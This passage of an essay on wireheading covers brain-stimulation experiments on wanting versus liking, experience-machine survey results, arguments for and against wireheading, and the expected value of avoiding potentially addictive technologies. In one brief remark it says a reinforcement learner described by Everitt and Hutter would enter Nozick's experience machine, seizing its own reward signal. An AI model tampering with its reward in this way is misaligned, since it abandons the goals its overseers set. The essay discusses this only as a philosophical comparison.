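She counted the episodes herself, and one patient is too few to establish that the treatment works. Her case is still a useful contrast with Portenoy's, because both women had electrodes deep in the brain but only Portenoy's patient became compulsive. The electrodes were in different places and the women had different histories, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from who controlled the switch.

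### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues distinguish *wanting*, the drive to get something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but partly separate brain systems produce them, so pleasure may not be why B-19 begged for the device.

Scott Alexander brought this point to LessWrong in "Are wireheads happy?", which raised the possibility that a person could crave the electrode without enjoying it much. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post there, "Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone", summarises the experiments.

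Researchers measure an animal's liking by its facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at pleasant tastes and gape at unpleasant ones, and human infants have similar expressions. In rats, the expressions change with circumstances much as people's reported pleasure does. Hungry rats lick their lips at sweet food more than full rats do. Water saltier than the sea makes both rats and people recoil, but when their bodies are short of salt, rats lick their lips and people say it tastes good.

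An animal shows how much it wants something by what it does to get it, such as how hard it works for food and how well it resists distraction. Wanting is distinct from liking, because altering dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, can change how much an animal wants a food without changing how much it likes it.

| Change in dopamine | Effect on wanting | Effect on liking |
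|---|---|---|
| Mice with raised dopamine | Work harder for sweet food and resist distraction more | No stronger liking expressions when they get it |
| People whose dopamine rises after taking a drug | The rise matches how much they say they want more | It doesn't match how much they say they like the drug |
| People who take amphetamine or cocaine while a treatment blocks or depletes their dopamine | They want the drug less | The drug's pleasure persists |
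| People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many dopamine cells | Not tested here | Chocolate milk tastes as pleasant as before |

An animal can even want something it has never enjoyed. In one experiment, researchers let rats become short of salt for the first time in their lives, then gave them intensely salty water. The rats had always found such water unpleasant, but their brains showed signs of wanting it the first time they encountered it while short of salt, before they could have learned that it would now taste good.

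A rat presses a lever to get something, so pressing is evidence of wanting. Rossi and Stutz stimulated their neglectful rats in the medial forebrain bundle, which carries dopamine fibres, and stimulating it releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour might get great pleasure from every press, or each pulse might mainly renew its urge to press again and give it little pleasure. Neither Olds nor Rossi and Stutz recorded the rats' expressions, so we can't tell from their counts which is right.

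Another finding suggests that some electrodes increase an appetite instead of satisfying it. Olds found that stimulating one forebrain site increased a rat's eating by almost 50%, yet the same rat pressed more than 1,000 times an hour for the stimulation. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. This puzzled Olds, because psychologists at the time believed that a reward was the reduction of a drive, so a rewarding current should have made the rat eat less. He suggested that the current might be reaching separate drive and reward areas that happened to be close together, which could have made the rat hungrier and pleased it at the same time.

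The number of times a rat presses a lever isn't a perfect measure of wanting either. In *Decreased intracranial self-stimulation after neuroleptics or 6-hydroxydopamine* (Fibiger, Carter and Phillips, 1976), rats given drugs that block dopamine pressed less for both food and stimulation. The researchers attributed this mainly to difficulty in moving, so a rat that presses less may still want the current as much as before.

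People can tell us how stimulation feels. Heath's patient B-19 described pleasure and warmth, which suggests that electrodes can produce more than craving. But his pleading doesn't show that the pleasure was extraordinary, because he could have badly wanted to continue even if each pulse was only mildly pleasant. To judge how good stimulation feels, we would need careful reports from many people while the current was on, separate from any record of how often they pressed the button.

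### Whether the effect wears off

Most pleasures fade with repetition or stop when we have had enough. Olds tested whether this happens with brain stimulation. Rats given the pedal for an hour a day usually pressed it at the same rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as he tested them. One rat with an electrode in the septal area responded the same way to the current every day for eight months.

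When Olds left rats with the pedal for 48 hours, how much they pressed it depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day, apparently because it was sated.

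So there is good evidence that, at some sites, rats' wanting doesn't wear off. But we can't tell from a steady rate of pressing whether the thousandth pulse feels as good as the first, for the same reason that we can't tell from a high rate how good the first one feels.

There is much less evidence from people. Taylor writes that nobody has observed tolerance to wireheading, but she cites no study that looked for it. She suggests that constant stimulation could permanently raise a person's usual level of happiness, whereas people adapt to most drugs. Portenoy's patient kept adjusting her current, which could mean that the old setting had stopped working or that she wanted more of something that still worked. The woman with the eating disorder was still having fewer episodes in the last four weeks of her three months of stimulation, so that benefit hadn't worn off. But the benefit was to her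 self-control, and a pleasure might not have lasted as long.

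## Whether a wireheaded life would be good for the person living it

Suppose the pleasure did last, and a surgeon could safely provide it for the rest of a person's life. Whether that life would be good for her depends on what makes any life go well, which we couldn't learn from more experiments on rats. Philosophers have often approached this question through an imaginary machine.

*Prudential hedonism*, the view most favourable to wireheading, is defined in Buscicchi's *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021) as the claim that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. A prudential hedonist can still recommend friendship and honest work, but only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. If an electrode would do that better over someone's whole life, then on this view she should have the electrode. The view doesn't cover what she owes to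 other people, so a prudential hedonist could agree that a mother who spent her days wireheading was wronging her children.

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a machine in which neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of somebody floating in a tank, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Everitt and Hutter's reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but Nozick expected people to refuse, and he took their refusal as a reason to reject hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his 1989 version lasts for life, the user forgets having chosen it, and everybody else has the same offer, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others.

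In its simplest form, the argument against hedonism is invalid. Most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, but it doesn't follow that reality is good in itself for people. Most people value wealth too, and somebody who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. A better version uses the refusals as evidence. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation, on this version, is that reality is worth caring about. The argument then depends on whether something else explains the refusals better.

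### Yudkowsky's pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be more fun than research. Yudkowsky answered that this was possible, so he would make sure never to take them.

He distinguishes the results of an action from the reasons for it. A writer with a headache may take ibuprofen partly to feel better and partly to finish an article. Similarly, people are often happy when they get what they want, but this doesn't show that they wanted it only for the happiness. To reduce all values to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result anybody ultimately cares about.

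Yudkowsky sees no value in objects that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody enjoys it, and the pill supplies just the enjoyment. He would also refuse to live in a simulation among mindless imitations of people, even if he could forget that he had moved there, so he isn't just avoiding the discomfort of knowing that they aren't real.

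One reader replied that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, valuing it must make him happy. But this reply makes hedonism true by definition, since no choice could count against it. An objection that is harder to answer is that people can care about things that do them no good. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that people have aims besides pleasure, but it doesn't follow that achieving those aims makes their own lives better.

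### What people choose, and why

Nozick's argument works only if people refuse the machine because they value reality. They might instead refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for whatever they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice, asking 72 American undergraduates whether they would leave a machine they were already in. In one version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that you have spent your life in an experience machine. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes a version in which he apologises for having connected the wrong person and offers to erase the conversation if you stay. De Brigard varied what the students knew about the life outside. Smith later tried a similar scenario on a more varied group in two countries.

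Dan Weijers gave students Nozick's original offer because De Brigard had not. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he gave each first-year marketing or philosophy student one of seven scenarios. In one, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Students given this scenario had to decide what would be best for Boris himself.

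| Study | Starting point | Alternative | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Reality | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | The machine | A maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | The machine | A millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | The machine | A life nothing like the present one | 59% |
| Smith | The machine | Starting life anew in reality | 71% |
| Weijers | Boris, half in each | Reality or the machine for good | 54.5% |

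Far more people chose the machine when they imagined already being in it, which shouldn't happen if people simply valued reality above pleasure. Status quo bias plausibly explains part of this difference. The prison result adds little, because someone can value reality and still not want to spend her life in prison. Smith also objected that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing every relationship one has. People who stay may be loyal to their families rather than attached to the status quo.

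An earlier run of Weijers's survey, with slightly different wording, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. When a stranger was offered a place in the machine, 48% of 93 students thought he should accept. When he had already divided his life between the machine and reality, 60% of 124 did. That 12-point difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it is much smaller than the difference between 16% and 54.5% in the table. Much of the rest of that larger difference may be due to choosing for a stranger and reading that the machine is vastly more enjoyable. The 54.5% also comes from only 77 students, too few to show that a majority of people would favour the machine.

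Some people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they don't accept the scenario as described. By Weijers's count, about a third of those who refused did so for reasons such as a fear that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of philosophers who chose reality misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of other people who chose it.

But status quo bias can't explain why 41% of De Brigard's students chose to leave the machine for a life unlike anything they knew, since the bias would have kept them in. They might have valued reality or hoped for something better. The bias doesn't support hedonism either. If it explains why people refuse to enter the machine, their refusals are no longer evidence for Nozick's view, but the machine may still be a bad choice.

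Rowland points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that the students who chose the machine for Boris could have valued reality too, but thought the extra pleasure outweighed it. He gave 81 people online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality.

Buscicchi calls the difficulty with such comparisons the *freebie problem*. Suppose you are 99% sure that hedonism is true, and think there is a 1% chance that living in reality is worth an extra 10 points to Boris. If both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality gives him an expected gain of $0.01\times 10=0.1$ points without any loss of pleasure, so you should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that few people are certain that reality has no value of its own, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

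### Being alone and being wrong

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Contact with reality* that Nozick's story leaves out details that the choice depends on, such as whether the user is *alone*, with no other conscious beings in her world, and how *wrong* she is about what is going on.

Isolation and false belief don't always occur together. Someone lying in bliss on a simulated beach is alone, but she needn't believe anything false. Carlsmith also imagines a physicist who delights in one discovery after another, while the machine feeds her reports of eclipses that don't happen even in the simulation and data from a simulated collider that never ran. She is badly wrong, and this matters to her because she works to find out how things are. If her colleagues and her husband are mindless figures that vanish when she looks away, she is also alone.

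This distinction weakens one argument for the machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) discusses Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users meet other people there and know the world is simulated, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about a life in which one is both alone and deceived.

Unlike someone in Nozick's machine, a person with an electrode may know exactly what the current does, so we can't object that she is living a lie. The objection has to be that she is missing things, such as friends or a discovery. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people would accept the machine but 53% would accept a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their pill changes how a person feels without changing how she perceives the world. The pill is therefore more like an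 electrode than the machine is, so surveys about the machine may overstate how many people object to wireheading. But people may object more to an electrode that stops them from doing anything else.

Carlsmith would leave the machine for a somewhat less pleasant real world, though he hesitates if that world would feel drab and empty. He doesn't think everyone has to agree, and he would be glad for a friend who chose the machine as a kind of rest once the world's problems were solved. He claims that it is reasonable to care about reality for its own sake. If you want to know what happened in ancient Rome, you can turn down a more entertaining false history without showing that the true one will make you happier.

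### The case for wireheading

In 2011 a LessWrong member asked the forum for one good reason why wireheading would be bad, meaning the extreme case in which a device finds all the brain's reward circuits and stimulates them directly. The member had collected the usual objections and thought they either were circular or relied on intuitions that not everybody has.

In the best part of the post, the writer asks how people can know that they value a thing in the world and not just the feeling they expect from it. If he wanted something, got it and felt no reward, he would conclude that he had predicted the reward badly, not that he had valued the thing for itself. On this account, people seek rewards and mistake their predictions for values, so an electrode would give them what they were seeking.

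A commenter replied with an imaginary machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Like the office robot that judges plans by its present model, it has no reason to edit its beliefs about how many there are. An agent can therefore use its expectations to choose without wanting the expectations themselves. People often seem to choose this way. A father who makes a will won't be alive to enjoy its effects. If he makes it for the peace of mind he enjoys now, as the defender could answer, then a pill that made him falsely remember signing it should suit him just as well, but most fathers would want the will.

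That example counters the claim that everyone values only feelings, but not one person's report, after careful thought, that she does. Several commenters accepted that people may differ on this. Others compared wireheading to death, because the person would no longer act on anything she had cared about. This gives anyone with such concerns a reason to refuse, but a hedonist would reply that a wireheaded person, unlike a dead one, feels pleasure.

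David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, avoids much of this dispute. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he argues that the rat at the lever has given people a mistaken idea of lifelong happiness. He proposes genetic changes that raise the level around which a person's mood varies, so that her mood still responds to events but she never feels bad.

Suppose a quarrel rates −3 for her, an ordinary evening 2, and a visit from a friend 5. Uniform bliss would set all three at 10, so she would gain no extra pleasure by inviting the friend. Raising her baseline by 8 would make them 5, 10 and 13. The quarrel would no longer be unpleasant, but it would still be the worst by the same margin. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change which action the office robot prefers. A raised baseline is hardly wireheading, because her pleasure still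 depends on what happens to her.

It also meets Yudkowsky's requirement, because a scientist with a higher baseline makes real discoveries and enjoys them more. But she might want to grieve for a dead friend, not just feel slightly less wonderful for a while. The arithmetic also assumes that people act on differences in pleasure rather than its level, so that someone who still feels fine after a quarrel would try to make up. Some people are naturally cheerful most of the time and live ordinary lives, which suggests that a high baseline can work, but not that doctors could safely raise it much further.

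### Bliss that keeps moving

Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, tries to design a good form of wireheading. He counts anyone who has changed their reward system to be happy all the time as a wirehead, which includes the descendants Pearce imagines. He divides intense pleasure into three kinds. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great. Slow euphoria comes from opioids or hugging somebody you love. Spiritual euphoria comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics, and concerns a person's view of life as a whole.

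The first pitfall he describes is forgetting that the brain adapts to counter a drug's effects. Repeated doses do less, and stopping produces the opposite feeling, so too much drug-induced calm leads to lasting anxiety and too much drug-induced excitement leads to mild depression. He thinks electrodes avoid this, although the evidence in people is limited.

The second pitfall is getting stuck in one kind of pleasure. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours. It can also change who they think they are. During intense fast euphoria, people may identify only with the present moment, and not with the future self for whom they might otherwise save for retirement.

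The third concerns society. Gómez-Emilsson uses *pure replicator* to mean a mind that doesn't care how it or anybody else feels and puts all its effort into surviving and multiplying. Happy people who can't earn a living may lose out to such minds. A good design therefore has to keep people able to learn, cooperate and do useful work.

He proposes a cycle in which each kind of euphoria would temporarily weaken a person's response to itself and make the next kind easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads work energetically in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. They are never unhappy but never feel compelled to stay in any one state.

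The cycle is a sensible answer to the second pitfall, because it makes variety part of the reward. But nobody knows how to build it, and Gómez-Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research. Unlike Pearce's raised baseline, the design also doesn't guarantee that pleasure will respond to real events. If the morning's energy arrives whether the work goes well or badly, the wirehead could enjoy years of useless work. Gómez-Emilsson includes an accurate picture of the world among the traits a wirehead should have, but knowing that the work is useless might not be enough to make her stop.

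### Whose judgement counts

A woman who refused an electrode but received one anyway might later call it the best thing that ever happened to her. Her approval deserves some weight, because she now knows what the current feels like. But the current may also have changed the standards by which she judges. Gómez-Emilsson describes people who, after intense euphoria, see ordinary life as only a platform for rare moments of real joy. She would give the same praise to a device that gave her no pleasure but made her approve of it. If she begged for more current, that wouldn't prove she enjoyed it either, because people can want something without liking it. Someone in Nozick's experience machine is an even worse judge, because she hasn't lived the life she approves of.

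If a device changes someone enough, the person who approves afterwards may not be the same person who refused beforehand. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw suggests that Nozick's machine would need to alter its users drastically, since most people would otherwise find it odd to discover that they could write as well as Proust. The usual reply is that the thought experiment assumes the same person survives. That assumption is fair when the question is about value, but a surgeon with a real device couldn't rely on it.

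A person who refuses wireheading beforehand does so with a mind that nobody has altered. An artificial agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals would refuse too, but it would protect mistaken goals as firmly as good ones. Similarly, a severely depressed patient may refuse treatment because nothing seems worth the trouble, and we don't conclude that recovery would be bad for her. So a person who refuses wireheading can be wrong about what would be good for her, but her refusal should still decide what a surgeon may do, because it is her brain.

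De Brigard's scenarios reveal a problem with using either judgement as a general test. A person might refuse to enter the machine, but also refuse to leave it if she had grown up in it. If her present refusal determines what is good for her, reality is better in the first case and the machine in the second, although the two lives on offer may be the same. If her later approval determines it, the better life is whichever one she gets used to. Someone who thinks a good life is just one in which a person gets what she wants could accept this, but would still have to decide whether to count the wants she has before the change or after it.

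A temporary trial would separate what she learns from how the stimulation changes her. She could try the electrode for a week, keep her memories, and decide some time after it is switched off. Carlsmith also thinks it makes sense to try both worlds before choosing one permanently. If she still wanted the electrode, and could explain why in terms her earlier self would have accepted, that would be much better evidence that the life is good for her than her praise during the stimulation.

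The week's trial is fair only if she can still refuse the device at the end of it. She might instead beg to keep it, as Heath's patient B-19 did, and go on craving it after the current is switched off.

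## Avoiding activities for fear of losing control over them

Some people would refuse to try wireheading even for a week, because they expect the trial to change what they want, so that by the end they could no longer choose to stop. They reason the same way about drugs, video games and apps. They may well believe the activity is pleasant, but they fear they would keep doing it long after it stopped being worth their time.

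### One scale from poetry to the electrode

The most direct statement of this fear is *A Disciplined Way to Avoid Wireheading*, which the user amitlevy49 posted on LessWrong on 7 May 2025. The version on the author's blog is titled *A Disciplined Way To Avoid Addiction*.

The argument begins with the claim that an animal craves the lever through the ordinary mechanism of craving, because the electrode stimulates neurons that evolved to make animals crave things. Activities differ only in how directly they trigger this mechanism. Everyday rewarding activities do so least directly and the electrode most directly, with pornography somewhere between and fentanyl close to the electrode. Addiction, as amitlevy49 uses the word, begins where the craving overpowers self-control, which is also a matter of degree.

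People also have a sense of what is worth doing that is steadier than their cravings. If asked before they first pulled the lever, most would say that a life spent pulling it would be bad. The author assumes as an axiom that this judgement should override the craving.

People also adapt to pleasure. A stronger source of pleasure raises happiness for a while, but happiness soon returns to its old level, and it recovers more slowly when the pleasure stops. The user ends up no happier and much less free. Taking up a stronger pleasure can be as easy as taking a pill, but giving it up is among the hardest things a person can do. amitlevy49 compares wireheading itself to a black hole, and thinks the danger is even greater for anyone who hopes to live more or less forever.

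Technology keeps producing stronger stimuli. Marcus Aurelius worried about the pull of poetry, according to the essay, and people now worry about TikTok, which takes up far more of their time. Nobody in 1886 could have been sure in advance that the original Coca-Cola, which contained cocaine, was safe to try. The only way to be confident is to pick a date and avoid technologies invented after it until evidence shows they aren't addictive. amitlevy49 applies this rule only to entertainment, where the danger seems greatest and the benefit smallest.

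A single scale is biologically plausible, but it doesn't show where the risk becomes worth worrying about. Heights also form a continuous scale, from a kerb to a cliff, and people step off kerbs every day without worry. There is also little evidence about the far end of the scale. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* counts only a few accidental cases in humans. The rats that starved could eat only during a limited daily session, when they also had to choose between food and current.

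### Temptation as a product

The worry about technology predates TikTok. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. He explains such cases with the idea of a *superstimulus*, which LessWrong's *Superstimuli* defines as a modern invention that satisfies an evolved desire better than anything in the ancestral environment could, at the expense of survival, reproduction or some other higher goal.

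Yudkowsky's example is a candy bar. For our ancestors, sweetness and fat were signs of nourishing food. A candy bar contains more sugar, salt and fat than anything they could have found, so it tastes better than any natural food without being healthier. Companies have a strong incentive to improve the taste, because people can't taste healthiness. Similarly, a company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so it has reason to keep making the game more addictive well past the point where it harms players. One reader objected that killing customers is bad business. Another replied that it is bad for the industry but can still be profitable for the company that does it.

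Yudkowsky adds that when people "just say no" to temptation, they use up a limited supply of mental energy. Psychologists have since come to doubt this. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran a standard test of the theory in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. But even if the theory is wrong, people still have reason to fear losing control, because those who mean to resist temptation sometimes fail.

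Graham (2010), in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution. Hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are concentrated forms of less addictive things. Technology gives people more of what they want, including things they would rather not want. Societies develop customs that protect people, but this took about a hundred years for cigarettes. If new addictions arrive faster than that, people have to work out for themselves what to avoid, and it becomes reasonable to "suspect everything new". Graham doesn't recommend avoiding everything, however. He would rather live in a world with wine, and he thinks most people can coexist with alcohol if they are careful.

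Both writers may be right about how products are changing. But a prospective player can't learn much from three deaths among millions of players.

### Working out the expected value

Suppose an activity is worth 2 to somebody, on whatever scale she likes, and losing control of it would cost her 500. If the probability of losing control is $p$, trying the activity has an expected value of

$$2-500\,p.$$

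At a risk of 1%, the expected loss is 5 and the total is −3, so she should avoid the activity. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.5 and the total is 1.5, so she should go ahead. The expected loss equals the benefit at a risk of $2/500$, or 1 in 250.

amitlevy49 gets from a rare disaster to a general rule through three claims, each of which affects a different number in this calculation. The first is that escape is hard, which makes the 500 large. If she loses 50 a year while hooked, ten years adds up to 500. If she could get out after one year, the loss would be 50, and she could accept a risk of up to 4%. The second is that improving technology raises $p$, or at least makes it harder to estimate. The third is that adaptation shrinks the 2. If it shrinks the 2 to nothing, even a one-in-a-million risk is too much.

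The benefit and the risk in this calculation have to cover the same period, which is easy to overlook. If 2 is the value of one evening's play but 1% is the chance of ever losing control, the comparison understates the benefit of playing. Somebody who plays once a week for ten years gets about 520 evenings, worth 1,040 in total, against an expected loss of 5. The fear then makes sense only if the risk is far higher than 1%, or if adaptation cancels most of the pleasure.

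### How many people lose control

The best figures are for drugs. *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) used interviews with about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of the people who had ever used a drug had at some point become dependent on it. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a later and larger American survey to estimate users' lifetime risk of dependence.

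| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

With a loss of 500, even a 9% risk gives an expected loss of 45, so a person who expects to gain only a little from any of these drugs has good reason not to start. The figures are also evidence against the single scale, because heroin's action on the brain is much closer to an electrode's than tobacco's is, yet in the first survey a larger share of tobacco users became dependent. Cigarettes are cheap, legal and easy to use twenty times a day, which has nothing to do with how directly they produce pleasure.

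Most users never became dependent, except users of nicotine in the later survey. So for most drugs, people are more like the office robot that learns slowly than the one that adopts a new estimate outright and uses the cap forever after one trial. But these people chose to try the drugs. Those who most feared losing control may never have started, so the risk for them could be higher than the survey suggests. Household surveys also miss many people whom drugs have killed, made homeless or put in prison.

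The risk looks much smaller for video games. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens et al., 2021) combined 53 studies with about 226,000 participants and estimated that 3% had the disorder, or about 2% when counting only the studies with the most careful sampling. *Internet Gaming Disorder* (Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama, 2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in four countries and put the figure between 0.3% and 1% of the general population. These percentages measure how many people have the problem at one time, not the chance that a new player will ever develop it. Still, they fall on both sides of the one-in-250 (0.4%) line, so we can't tell from them whether an average person should try a game she expects to enjoy only briefly.

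Most people, though, know something about how their own risk differs from the average. One of Yudkowsky's readers found certain games far more addictive than most people do, and so had never bought or played World of Warcraft. If that reader's risk was 5%, the expected loss was 25, and staying away was sensible even if nearly everyone else could play safely. The reader also thought that such customers might deter companies from making games too addictive, because those games would lose them.

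Another reader argued in economic terms that people who can't resist candy bars can choose to work where there are no vending machines, and that such arrangements are enough unless people underestimate their weakness. Someone else replied that the number of miserable addicts suggests they do. That is a strong point about people in general, but it gives no reason to doubt a person who already stays away because of what she knows about herself.

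Short videos may instead do moderate harm to many people. In *How do you deal w super stimuli* (2025), Logan Riggs guesses that half of his readers waste an hour and a half a day on stimuli they don't endorse, and that a tenth waste five hours or more. The estimate is shoddy, as he says, because he started from average social media use and assumed that people ideally want half an hour. But if about half of users do lose control to that extent, a loss far smaller than 500 would still matter. A 50% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 10.

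Riggs thinks he got hooked on short videos because they gave him no time to reflect. He used to be able to stop a long video in the middle, when his desire for the next one was weak. But short videos end within seconds, so he was always at the point of wanting one more.

### Whether adaptation cancels the gain

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the term "hedonic treadmill". *The hedonic treadmill dilemma* quotes their pessimistic claim that people seek stronger stimulation "merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure".

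The best-known evidence for this is weak. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the others at 3.8. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. More than a decade later, winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effect on how happy they felt was smaller. People seem to adapt, but not always completely, and amitlevy49's argument depends on nearly complete adaptation.

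Money isn't entertainment, so an experiment on social media is a closer test. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen American users deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. This freed about an hour a day, and they reported slightly higher well-being than users who kept their accounts, by about 0.09 standard deviations. The avoider doesn't need a larger improvement than this, because if people are no worse off without the platform, it adds roughly nothing to their happiness, and even a small risk of losing control outweighs that benefit. We can't generalize from four weeks of Facebook use in an election season to other platforms, let alone to games.

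The argument from adaptation also gives no reason to prefer novels and concerts to the latest app, because if adaptation cancels the gain from every new pleasure, it cancels theirs too. amitlevy49 avoids this problem by counting things other than pleasure, and accepts a new peak of enjoyment when it comes with a new peak of real value. But a new game could have real value too, for instance if somebody plays it with friends. One of Yudkowsky's readers got much the same stimulation from favourite games as from favourite novels, and found Terry Pratchett more addictive than some of the best games.

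It is also odd to expect adaptation to the electrode itself. At some brain sites, rats kept pressing the lever at the same rate for months, so at least their craving didn't wear off.

### How hard it is to stop

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover, so the black hole is a bad comparison. Using the same survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated the lifetime probability of recovering from dependence at 84% for nicotine, 91% for alcohol, 97% for cannabis and 99% for cocaine. These figures are probably too high, since the survey couldn't include people who had died of their addiction.

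However, recovery can take a very long time. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered after about five years, but for nicotine it took about 26. Hughes, Keely and Naud (2004) estimated in *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers* that only 3% to 5% of smokers who try to quit without help are still abstinent six to twelve months after a given attempt. So stopping is harder than starting, but the loss is finite. That also weakens the point about living forever, because 26 years is a smaller part of a longer life. The point would still apply to a stimulus that nobody could ever give up, if anyone invents one.

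Limits seem to help a little. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of about 2,000 Android users a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Over twelve weeks it reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to set limits. In the earlier Facebook experiment, people who had left for four weeks later used it over a fifth less than the others did. So people can change these habits without giving up the activity for good.

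The readers who answered Riggs had mixed experiences. One had found website blockers too easy to turn off, so they had gone without internet at home for more than three years, which gained them about three hours a day. They went to bed four hours earlier at first, but later only two hours earlier. Another relied on a blocker that allowed three 15-minute sessions a day, and watched far more videos when an update broke it. A third found that complete abstinence almost never worked and recommended mindful use instead.

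The most sceptical reply came from someone who had given up several vices, only to find that each time another took its place, rarely a useful one. In this person's view, people binge because they can't think of anything better to do, so removing the videos just leaves them bored. An exciting project helped, if it had a first step that could start at once. Riggs had been doing well for two weeks when he wrote his post, and joked about how short that was.

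We can't estimate from these stories how often each method works, because people choose their own methods and report whatever they like. But the stories suggest that a person who has started an activity usually has some options between quitting and losing control. Someone who refuses to start could reply that never smoking is easier than smoking two cigarettes a day, and for cigarettes that is surely right.

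### Choosing a cut-off date

The argument for avoidance is strongest for cigarettes, because a large share of smokers become dependent, quitting takes many attempts, and people who never start miss little. It is weakest for something like a new board game, which players enjoy and hardly anyone loses control over. A rule based on dates treats both cases alike until evidence comes in.

But waiting for evidence can be better than either trying everything or refusing forever. Suppose that one new entertainment in ten is dangerous, and that 10% of the people who try a dangerous one lose control of it. The overall risk is 1%, so trying a new one at once is worth −3, as before. Now suppose its benefit of 2 is spread evenly over ten years, and that after two years everybody knows whether it is dangerous. A person who waits gives up 0.4 of the benefit. Nine times in ten she goes on to enjoy the remaining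 1.6, and otherwise she leaves it alone. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.9\times 1.6=1.44,$$

which beats both −3 and the 0 she gets from never trying it.

Waiting to see how an activity affects other people works only if some of them try it first. Graham compares these people to canaries in a coal mine, whose sad example teaches everyone else. Their experience shows only the average danger, so a person who is unusually susceptible has to be more cautious than it suggests.

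Fifteen years before amitlevy49 proposed the rule, Graham noticed a more serious gap in suspecting only new things, which is that old things also become more addictive. He had avoided most addictions but got hooked on the internet because it became addictive while he was already using it. A 2025 cut-off date would let someone keep every app she already had, even though the company behind an app could change what it shows her the next morning. In 2010, Graham's own precautions were to take long hikes and to do without an iPhone, so that he wouldn't have the internet with him outside the house. Unlike a cut-off date, these precautions fit the particular problem he had.

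amitlevy49 concedes that waiting has a cost, because most technology has real benefits, and calls the rule a stopgap until there is a painless cure for severe addiction. The essay mentions Ozempic as a promising way to suppress cravings, and a reader suggested looking into naltrexone, a drug that doctors already prescribe for alcohol and opioid dependence. If treatments like these get better, the 500 shrinks and fewer activities are worth avoiding.

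### Leaving while it is still possible

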